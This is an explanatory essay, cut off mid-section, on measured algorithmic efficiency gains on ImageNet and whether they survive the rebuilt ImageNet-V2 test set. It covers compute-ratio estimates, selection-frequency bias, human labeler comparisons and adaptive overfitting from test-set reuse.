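# Whether ImageNet efficiency gains hold on new test sets and under distribution shift

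## What an ImageNet efficiency gain measures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the name of an object it shows. Computer vision researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers. Starting in 2010, its creators ran a yearly competition on part of the collection. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 competition by a wide margin, and for years afterwards designers of new classifiers reported their results on the same benchmark.

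Later networks were more accurate than AlexNet, and by 2019 a network could be trained to AlexNet's accuracy with about 1/44 of the compute (the amount of calculation). Figures like this matter outside computer vision because they can be used to measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets the same compute and data yield better performance. AI also improves because people build faster chips and buy more of them, and forecasters want to know how much each source contributes. They often combine the two as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

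A gain on ImageNet could come from better object recognition, but it could also come partly from years of adjusting methods to one set of labeled images. Telling these apart requires being clear about what the efficiency figures measure.

### The photographs and the score

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's data. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, spread over 1,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and some are very specific, including 120 dog breeds. To fill a category, the team entered its name and synonyms into image search engines in several languages, then paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check whether each image showed the object. Several workers voted on each image,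 and the team kept it only if a convincing majority accepted it. It asked for more votes in harder categories, such as Burmese cats, than in easier ones, such as cats in general. The team also rechecked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The training and evaluation images differ a little in origin. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the ImageNet team also collected the evaluation images up to three years after the training images.

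Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the image indicates which one is the label. The competition therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the classifier's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is its first guess. The copy of AlexNet in PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, scores 79.1% on top-5 and 56.5% on top-1.

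Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and keep the test set for a final check. The ImageNet organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test images, so anyone who wanted a score had to submit predictions to a server that limited the number of attempts. The validation labels were public and could be used without limit. Recht and colleagues explain that, as a result, most researchers both develop their methods and report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. In nearly all published comparisons, "the original test set" refers to these images.

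### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Accuracy alone doesn't clearly show algorithmic progress, because a network can gain accuracy from a better design or from more computation. To separate the two, Hernandez and Brown (2020), both at OpenAI, fixed an accuracy level in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and asked how much training compute different designs needed to reach it. They took the idea from older parts of computer science, where two sorting methods can be compared by counting the steps each takes to sort the same list. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) used to train a model. An estimate that fixes an accuracy level is a threshold measure, and its result is a compute ratio, which is the old method's training compute divided by the new method's at that level. *A Rosetta Stone for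 AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same approach to recent AI models.

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level that PyTorch's AlexNet reaches after 90 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. They trained a range of later designs from scratch, mostly with PyTorch's suggested settings, and noted how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet. The compute then follows from a multiplication:

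$$\text{training compute} = \text{FLOPs per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

Running one image through AlexNet takes 0.77 billion FLOPs. Multiplying by 1.28 million images and 90 epochs gives about 8.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the forward passes. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is therefore three times as large, or about 266 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, takes 0.39 billion FLOPs per image and needed four epochs, so the same calculation gives 6 petaFLOPs, about 44 times less than AlexNet.

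The table lists, in order, the networks that held the efficiency record. The measurements are from Hernandez and Brown, and the dates are from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, an online list of such records.

| Network | Date | Epochs to reach threshold | Billion FLOPs per image | Total petaFLOPs | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
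| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

(Hernandez and Brown's appendix heads the column of totals "teraflop/s-days", but the numbers in it are petaFLOPs. The online list has the right units, with AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b0 at 0.069. The ratios are the same either way.)

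Newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy with less training compute in two ways. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needs far fewer passes through the training data, whereas the ShuffleNets need many passes but use very little compute on each. Some well-known networks do badly on this measure. VGG-11 needed 368 petaFLOPs to match AlexNet, more than AlexNet itself, and ResNet-50 needed 119, although both reach much higher accuracy if training continues. The measure therefore favors networks that reach a modest accuracy with little compute, which wasn't the aim of most of these designers.

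A 44-fold gain over seven years is about five and a half doublings, or one every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16. They estimate that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher threshold, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. They estimate a 10-fold saving in training compute at that level, with a doubling time of 17 months. EfficientNet-b1, a somewhat larger relative of b0, took 71 epochs to reach it. This estimate is rougher than the 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown call the check shallow and show no worked calculation, and the published numbers are not quite consistent. A 10-fold gain over the four years they list would mean a doubling every 14 or 15 months, not 17. The online list has 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a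 ratio of 23. The 0.75 may leave out the factor of three for the backward pass, in which case the ratio is nearer 8.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to sparser connections inside the networks, batch normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training), residual connections (which let signals skip layers), automated search for good designs, and a better match between a network's size and its task. This is mostly informed judgement, since they removed individual ideas to test their effect in only a few cases. None of these ideas has much to do with photographs of objects in particular, so the gain may not be special to ImageNet. They also found a faster gain in machine translation, 61-fold in three years, but they consider it an open question how far such rates extend to other tasks.

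### Choices that move the figure

The measured efficiency gain depends considerably on how long AlexNet was trained. The network reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 epochs, nearly a third of its training, added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping at epoch 62 would have reduced the compute ratio from 44 to 30.

The learning rate matters even more. This is the size of the steps in which a network adjusts its weights, and it usually falls in the course of training. Under the standard schedule it dropped tenfold after 30 epochs, accuracy jumped, and many of the newer designs crossed AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drop with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. Final accuracy hardly changed, but measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. The effect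 on a single entry can be drastic: if GoogLeNet had needed 31 epochs and not 8, its compute ratio would have been 1.1. (The EfficientNet figures came from one of that network's designers, who reran the training with a warm-up phase of one epoch where the usual recipe has five.)

Hernandez and Brown adjusted the newer methods but not AlexNet. They argue that the comparison still disadvantages the newer methods, because only AlexNet's designers were aiming for AlexNet's accuracy. When they shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to that accuracy, its efficiency improved 2.1-fold. Their argument is good for model size but less convincing for the training schedule, because they report no smoothed run of AlexNet for comparison.

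The figure also covers only the final training run, a limitation that OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the company's summary of the work, states openly. That matters most for the last entry in the table. As *EfficientNet* (2019) explains, a computer search produced the b0 design by looking for networks with a high value of

$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{FLOPs per image}}{400\ \text{million}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

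Under this rule, doubling a network's compute multiplies its score by about 0.95, so a network that used twice as much compute had to be about 5% more accurate to compete. The 6 petaFLOPs exclude the compute used by the search itself. The overall pace doesn't depend on the search, though, because the gain up to ShuffleNet v2 is 25-fold in six years, which is also a doubling roughly every 16 months.

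Even AlexNet's training compute is uncertain. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates it at about 500 petaFLOPs, based on two graphics chips running for five or six days at an assumed third of their top speed. Hernandez and Brown count operations instead and get 266, a little over half as much. They use this method for both old and new networks, so some of the error should cancel in the ratio.

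AlexNet's accuracy depends on the version. The 2012 competition entry had a top-5 accuracy of 83.6%, or 84.7% with extra training data. Hernandez and Brown give 83.0% as the original paper's result, but that figure is for the 2010 competition's data. Their threshold of 79.1% comes from PyTorch's version, which is a single network with a simplified training recipe, whereas the best published results averaged several networks.

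### An estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided the choice of a threshold. They retrained nothing. They took 124 published models, recorded each one's year, training compute, number of training images and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and fitted a single formula to all of them:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

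$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \log(\text{data})$$

Here $P$ is top-1 accuracy, and $C$ and $D$ are effective compute and effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Erdil and Besiroglu express compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet the year, compute and data terms are zero, leaving only the constants $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$, which they estimate at 0.889 and 1.783. That makes the compute factor 0.71 and the data factor 0.86, and the predicted accuracy is their product, 61%. Because the factors multiply, too little compute or too little data limits accuracy. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, the predicted accuracy can't exceed 86%, however much compute is used.

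The year terms represent algorithmic progress. Each year adds 0.159 to $C$, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × log 2, or 0.107. By the central estimates, about eight months of better methods therefore adds as much to $C$ as doubling the compute. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data and report an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. The corresponding gain in the use of data is small, and they can't distinguish it from zero.

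The interval around the nine-month estimate includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, but the two rates imply very different gains over seven years. Halving every 8.95 months would cut the compute needed for a given accuracy about 670-fold, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold. At the slow end of the interval, the reduction would be only 10-fold. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, nevertheless uses the nine-month figure to help estimate how much further algorithms could improve.

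Part of the difference comes from the data. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations because they found the reported accuracies unreliable, while nearly all the models Hernandez and Brown measured were re-implementations. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out models found by architecture search, reasoning that these probably respond differently to extra compute. EfficientNet-b0, the end point of the 44-fold trend, is one of these models. Their sample does include models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, which OpenAI's list forbids.

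Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations of their own. One is that a threshold as low as AlexNet's understates progress. (They give AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, but that is the top-1 error of its averaged version, whose accuracy was about 63%, as given in their own appendix.) The other is that re-implementations benefit from better software libraries, which would make the old networks look better. The library argument seems weaker to me for comparisons of operation counts, since a faster library shortens the running time without changing the number of operations.

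The formula also assumes that methods improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this is not a finding, because they have too little data to show whether the pace changed. Work on language models suggests that the assumption can matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured rate for those models depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison, and that most of the gain grows with the scale of training. The broad division of credit for ImageNet progress seems safer. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

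### Four things a gain could be special to

Both estimates use accuracy on ImageNet to determine when two methods are equally good. ImageNet results also influenced which methods researchers kept using. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that batch normalization, for example, spread because it worked on ImageNet, and asks when such gains are evidence of better image classification in general. There are at least four reasons they might not be, and each requires a different experiment to test.

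A gain could be specific to the test images. For years, researchers tested variants on the same 50,000 photographs and kept the ones that scored best. Some variants may have scored best because they happened to suit those photographs, which would inflate the scores. This is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers can check for it by collecting new photographs with the same procedure and running the old networks on them.

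A network can also raise its score by learning which of several reasonable names the labeling procedure tends to attach to a picture, a skill of little use elsewhere. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the search query determined an image's proposed label before any crowdworker saw it. Workers only confirmed or rejected that label, without seeing similar categories to choose from. If a search for "strawberry" turned up a picture of a strawberry and an apple, "strawberry" counts as correct and "apple" as wrong. To test for this effect, one would keep the photographs and have people judge the labels afresh.

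An efficiency gain may also depend on the kind of photograph in ImageNet. Most of its pictures are ones that somebody chose to take and put online, and that a search engine returned for the name of an object. The object tends to be prominent. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it fills 36% of the frame on average in the competition's images, compared with 24% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark. A method that is good at such pictures could lose its advantage on sketches, or on objects at odd angles in cluttered rooms. Researchers call a systematic difference between training and test images distribution shift, and they study it by testing networks on different pictures of the same categories.

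Finally, a gain could be specific to ImageNet's task, which is to choose one of a thousand labels for each image. Different designs may work better for locating objects, tracing their outlines or reading medical scans. A gain specific to the task would still be progress in naming objects, unless it held only on the 50,000 test images.

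## ImageNet-V2: what happened when the test set was rebuilt

Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the ImageNet team's collection procedure. It has 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 categories. They modeled it on the original test set, where any adaptive overfitting should be easiest to find. The cleanest check would have used images that the ImageNet team collected along with the original test set and kept hidden for several years, but Recht and colleagues knew of none, so they collected new ones.

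### Collecting the photographs again

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for each category's name and its synonyms. They began with photographs uploaded in the year starting July 11, 2012, the day after the ImageNet team released the competition data. They avoided ImageNet's own collection period, although its dates would have matched better, because the ImageNet team might already have taken the best photographs and near-copies of old ImageNet images might have slipped in. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance because Flickr's relevance ranking may rely on networks trained on ImageNet, which would have favored pictures such networks already recognize. For categories with too few good photographs, they widened the search, for example with translated names or a second year of uploads. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

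Many of the candidates were blurry or didn't show the object. Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to filter them, as the ImageNet team had done. Each worker saw a category's definition and a grid of 48 images, and selected the ones that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained a few images from the original test set, so the same workers judged both old and new images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

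Recht and colleagues then used selection frequency to choose which candidates entered the test set, and they tried three rules. Under the main rule, MatchedFrequency, they sorted each category's original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. They did this separately for each category because selection frequencies vary a lot between categories. Workers nearly always selected the African elephants, but many took "nail", which in ImageNet means the fastener, to mean a fingernail. Under Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per category from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. Under TopImages, they took the ten images per category with the highest selection frequency. "ImageNet-V2" without further detail usually means the MatchedFrequency version.

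Before running any network on the new images, the ImageNet-V2 team looked through all of them and replaced the wrong or duplicate ones, which took 33 rounds. At one point, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The original test set had fewer of these, so the team replaced some with photos of live sharks. Such choices are subjective, but the main results also hold for the version from before the review.

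### Three possible sources of a lower score

A network can score lower on the new images for three reasons. To separate them, let $S$ be the original test set and $S'$ the new one. Let $D$ stand for the unlimited supply of images that the original procedure could have produced, and $D'$ for the supply from the repeated procedure. With $A$ for a network's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

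$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

(Recht and colleagues write this with error rates, which reverses the signs, and call the last part the generalization gap.)

The adaptivity gap measures adaptive overfitting. It is a network's accuracy on the 50,000 original validation images minus its accuracy on fresh images from the same procedure. The distribution gap is the network's accuracy on fresh images from the original procedure minus its accuracy on images from the repeated procedure, and it is positive if the repeated procedure yields harder images. The sampling error comes from which 10,000 images happened to be chosen for the new set.

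Only the sampling error is easy to calculate. Nobody had chosen a network by its results on the new images, so ordinary statistics apply. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval is at most two. The other two parts both depend on $A_D$, which nobody can measure without more images from the original procedure. We therefore can't tell from a single network's drop whether overfitting or harder images caused it, so Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied across networks from different years.

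### What the networks scored

Recht et al. tested networks from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018, along with their own version of Fisher vectors, a leading method from before AlexNet. All of them lost accuracy on the new test set, most networks by 11 to 14 points, far more than sampling error could produce. The table gives top-1 accuracy for some of them.

| Model | Original test set (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
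|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23 → 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 → 30 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

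The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new test set, close to the 89% that the 2013 competition winner scored on the original data. Recht and colleagues equate this drop to about five years of progress.

The ranking hardly changed, however. A network's original accuracy predicts its new accuracy well, and a straight line describes the relation:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

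The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the original test set came with slightly more than one point on ImageNet-V2. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 points on the new ones.

The other two versions of the test set show how much the filtering matters. Their images came from the same pool, and Recht and colleagues checked the labels in the same way.

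| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The networks did better on TopImages than on the original test set. Choosing different images from the same pool can therefore change top-1 accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks that came after AlexNet. (This excludes the SqueezeNets, whose designers aimed only for AlexNet's accuracy.) A small difference in filtering could easily account for a 12-point drop. But MatchedFrequency was supposed to rule out such a difference, and its images had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original ones, so by that measure they should have been a little easier.

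### The argument from the slope

Recht and colleagues concluded that harder images, rather than overfitting, caused most of the drop. They argued mainly from the order in which the networks appeared, since later designs followed more rounds of testing on the same 50,000 images. If overfitting caused the drop, later networks should have a larger adaptivity gap and lose more accuracy on new images, and the slope of the line should be less than 1. The measured slope is greater than 1, and later, more accurate networks lost slightly less than AlexNet did.

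The same team found an even steeper slope, 1.69, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take much less compute than experiments on ImageNet, so researchers have probably tuned more methods to it. On a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images, the weakest method lost 15 points and the best lost only 3.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a harder test set can produce one without any help from overfitting or its absence. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that shows why. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each network has a skill $s$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy $A$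 satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The left-hand side is the accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every network falls by the same distance on this scale. That distance is fewer percentage points for a network at 83% than for one at 57%, so the slope in plain percentages is above 1. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but they found that the probit scale fits their ImageNet results better than plain percentages do.

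On CIFAR-10, the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an early one called cuda-convnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Both drops are about 0.45 on the probit scale. The slope of 1.69 is therefore roughly what uniformly harder images would produce, with no sign that later networks lost anything extra. On ImageNet, Fisher vectors fell by 0.32 on the same scale, AlexNet by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. If PNASNet had fallen only as far as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. The 1.5-point difference could be a trace of overfitting, or it could mean that the new images vary more in difficulty. It isn't much larger than the sampling error, and it is small compared with PNASNet's 28-point gain over AlexNet on the new images.

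The argument has another gap, which Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Overfitting might have inflated every network's original score by about the same amount. If tuning had added five points to all the original scores, including AlexNet's, the slope would be the same, so comparing networks can't detect a constant effect. Recht and colleagues write that testing for one would probably require new images that really come from the original distribution.

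The ImageNet-V2 researchers used ImageNet's own training data as the closest available substitute for a fresh sample of the original test set. They set aside five groups of 50,000 training images and, for each group, trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining images plus the validation images. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the held-out groups, 92.5% on the original test set, and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. If model developers' choices had suited the original test images in particular, accuracy on the held-out groups should have been noticeably lower than on that test set. The training images come from a wider range of search engines and may be slightly easier, which could hide a small difference. They also aren't entirely fresh, because developers choose settings that give high accuracy on them. But a hidden difference of eight points, enough to explain the whole drop on ImageNet-V2,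 looks very unlikely.

### Why the matched images were harder

The new images were much harder than the originals, even though their selection frequencies matched. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the matching itself.

They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, while those in pile B are fair. Someone who wants to find coins in pile B that match pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this by luck. The kept coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but they are still fair and would land heads about five times in another ten flips. The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake because they were used to choose the coins.

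Selection frequencies work the same way, with ten workers in place of ten flips. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate. Most Flickr candidates are poor pictures of their category, so one that eight out of ten workers selected is likely to have a true frequency somewhat below 80%. An ImageNet image with the same result is more likely to have a true frequency above 80%, because it had already passed the ImageNet team's own vote. Matching images by their estimated frequencies therefore pairs worse new images with better old ones, even if every worker is careful and impartial.

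Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a simplified case. Let the true selection frequencies $s$ follow one distribution among Flickr candidates, $p_{\text{flickr}}(s) = \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, and a slightly better one among ImageNet images, $p_1(s) = \text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$. (Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.) If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

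$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is in effect an unfiltered draw from Flickr. With 40 workers the share is 9%, and it approaches zero only as the number of workers grows without limit.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the original test set. Each grid mixed images from both sets, and workers couldn't tell which was which. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, so the new images went from two points ahead to four and a half behind. Both of the new averages are higher than the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom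 and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. They see no reason for this to favor one set over the other.

The bias also shows up in the judgments that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes makes the matched images harder. They also matched images using half of the votes, and the matched set's average fell from 0.71 to 0.69 when they measured it with the other half.

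Engstrom and colleagues estimated what each network would score on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker results cuts the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But 40 votes are still noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remains. Correcting for it with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduces the drop to 4.6 points. Their final estimate, which comes from a statistical model of the true frequencies and of how accuracy depends on them, leaves 3.6 points unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. By this estimate, differences in selection frequency account for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

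### What remains of the argument

The correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for the networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The difficulty model predicts a decrease, because harder images partly explain a slope above 1 and the correction removes most of the extra difficulty. With the slope this close to 1, the claim that better networks lose less accuracy on new images no longer has clear support.

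The more important half of the argument still holds. Heavy overfitting by later networks would push the slope well below 1, but the corrected interval goes down only to 0.92. If the slope were 0.92 all the way from AlexNet to PNASNet, about 24 of the 26.4 points gained on the original test set would carry over to new images, a loss of about two points. The loss could be a little over three points when measured against the slope of about 1.05 that the difficulty model predicts for images that are still a few points harder.

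The correction shrinks the constant penalty that could be blamed on overfitting from nearly 12 points to about 3.6, or 5 at the top of the interval. Other causes also contribute to that remainder, and Engstrom and colleagues name two. Some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction's model ignores. The original images have also passed two rounds of human judgment several years apart, while the new ones have passed only the recent round. Both would make the new images look worse even without overfitting. However, Recht and colleagues removed wrong images from the new set by hand, which made it a bit easier and could conceal a small penalty.

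### People and newer networks on the same images

The correction explains most of the drop, but the new images have valid labels and networks still do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether people do worse too. Five trained people, all authors of the paper, labeled 1,000 images from each test set in mixed order. They could look at 100 training images per category and a guide they had written to categories that are hard to tell apart. Because many images show more than one object, an answer counted as correct if it was among the labels that human reviewers had accepted for that image. The same reviewers judged both sets by the same rules.

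| Labeler or network | Original images (%) | ImageNet-V2 images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| EfficientNet-B8 (AdvProp training) | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

(The drops were calculated from unrounded accuracies.) All the networks lost between 5 and 8 points, while no person's accuracy changed by more than one point. Three of the five people had seen the images while reviewing labels more than six months earlier, but accuracy was just as stable for the two who hadn't. This fits with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues found. A casual worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures will miss a small or oddly placed object, but a trained person who spends 26 seconds on each image,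 the median in this experiment, can usually still name it. The networks evidently have more trouble with such pictures.

Recht and colleagues tested networks from 2018 or earlier, but the 44-fold gain in training efficiency ends with EfficientNet-b0, from 2019. The EfficientNet-B8 result helps fill that gap, though only indirectly, because B8 is much larger than b0 and was trained differently. B8's accuracy dropped less than that of ResNet-50, an older design. If the EfficientNet family's scores came from overfitting, B8's accuracy should have dropped more.

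In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks, from older designs such as ResNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt V2. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 networks it was less than one point. They conclude that the drop largely comes from scoring images with several objects as if they had only one correct label.

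That conclusion seems too strong, because the extra labels for the two test sets came from different projects. In the original test set, 16% of images have more than one label, and those labels came from an earlier relabeling effort. In ImageNet-V2 the share is 48%, and the labels came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. When Shankar and colleagues judged both sets by the same rules, the shares were much closer, at 30.0% and 34.4% according to Anzaku and colleagues. Each extra accepted label gives a network another way to be right, so labeling ImageNet-V2 more generously would narrow the gap by itself. For scoring with several labels, the drop of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues measured is more reliable.

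## Why reusing one test set did little visible harm

ImageNet-V2 gave no clear sign that years of reusing one test set had inflated the scores of later networks. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the textbook rule of collecting fresh data whenever a procedure depends on data already used. ImageNet researchers mostly broke this rule, so one would have expected worse. Statistical theory shows how much harm reuse can do in principle, and offers several reasons why it usually does much less.

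### What adaptive overfitting is

A network's adaptivity gap is its accuracy on the test set minus its accuracy on fresh images from the same source. If nobody looked at test scores while designing the network, the gap is zero on average, though chance makes it positive for some networks and negative for others. If designers kept the variants that scored best on the test set, the gap tends to be positive, and this upward bias is called adaptive overfitting.

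In ordinary overfitting, a network memorizes details of its training images and then does badly on any others, so a test set exposes the problem. Adaptive overfitting happens when designers fit choices such as layer sizes and learning rates to the test set itself, so that set can't expose it. The network never trains on the test images, which affect it only through those choices. Sensitivity to distribution shift is a separate problem, because a network can lose accuracy on a new kind of photograph even if its designers never saw a test score.

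### The best of a million networks

Imagine a million networks that each have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and make their mistakes independently. Their scores on 50,000 images still differ by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0018,$$

or 0.18 percentage points. The highest of $k$ such scores exceeds the true accuracy by roughly the standard error times $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$. For a million networks, the square root is about 5.3, so the winner's score is inflated by about 0.9 points. (The formula gives 0.94, which is slightly high. The exact average is about 0.87.) The inflation grows very slowly with the number of attempts: it's about 0.6 points for a thousand networks and 1.1 for a billion.

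Real networks differ in accuracy, which reduces the inflation further. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer among a million networks wins mostly because it is more accurate, and luck adds only about 0.15 points to its score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates that, at 75.6% accuracy, someone could evaluate 257,397 networks on a test set of this size and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the network's true accuracy.

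This kind of selection is far too weak to explain the 26 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet. It could not easily produce even the 3.6-point drop on ImageNet-V2 that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained.

### When later choices depend on earlier scores

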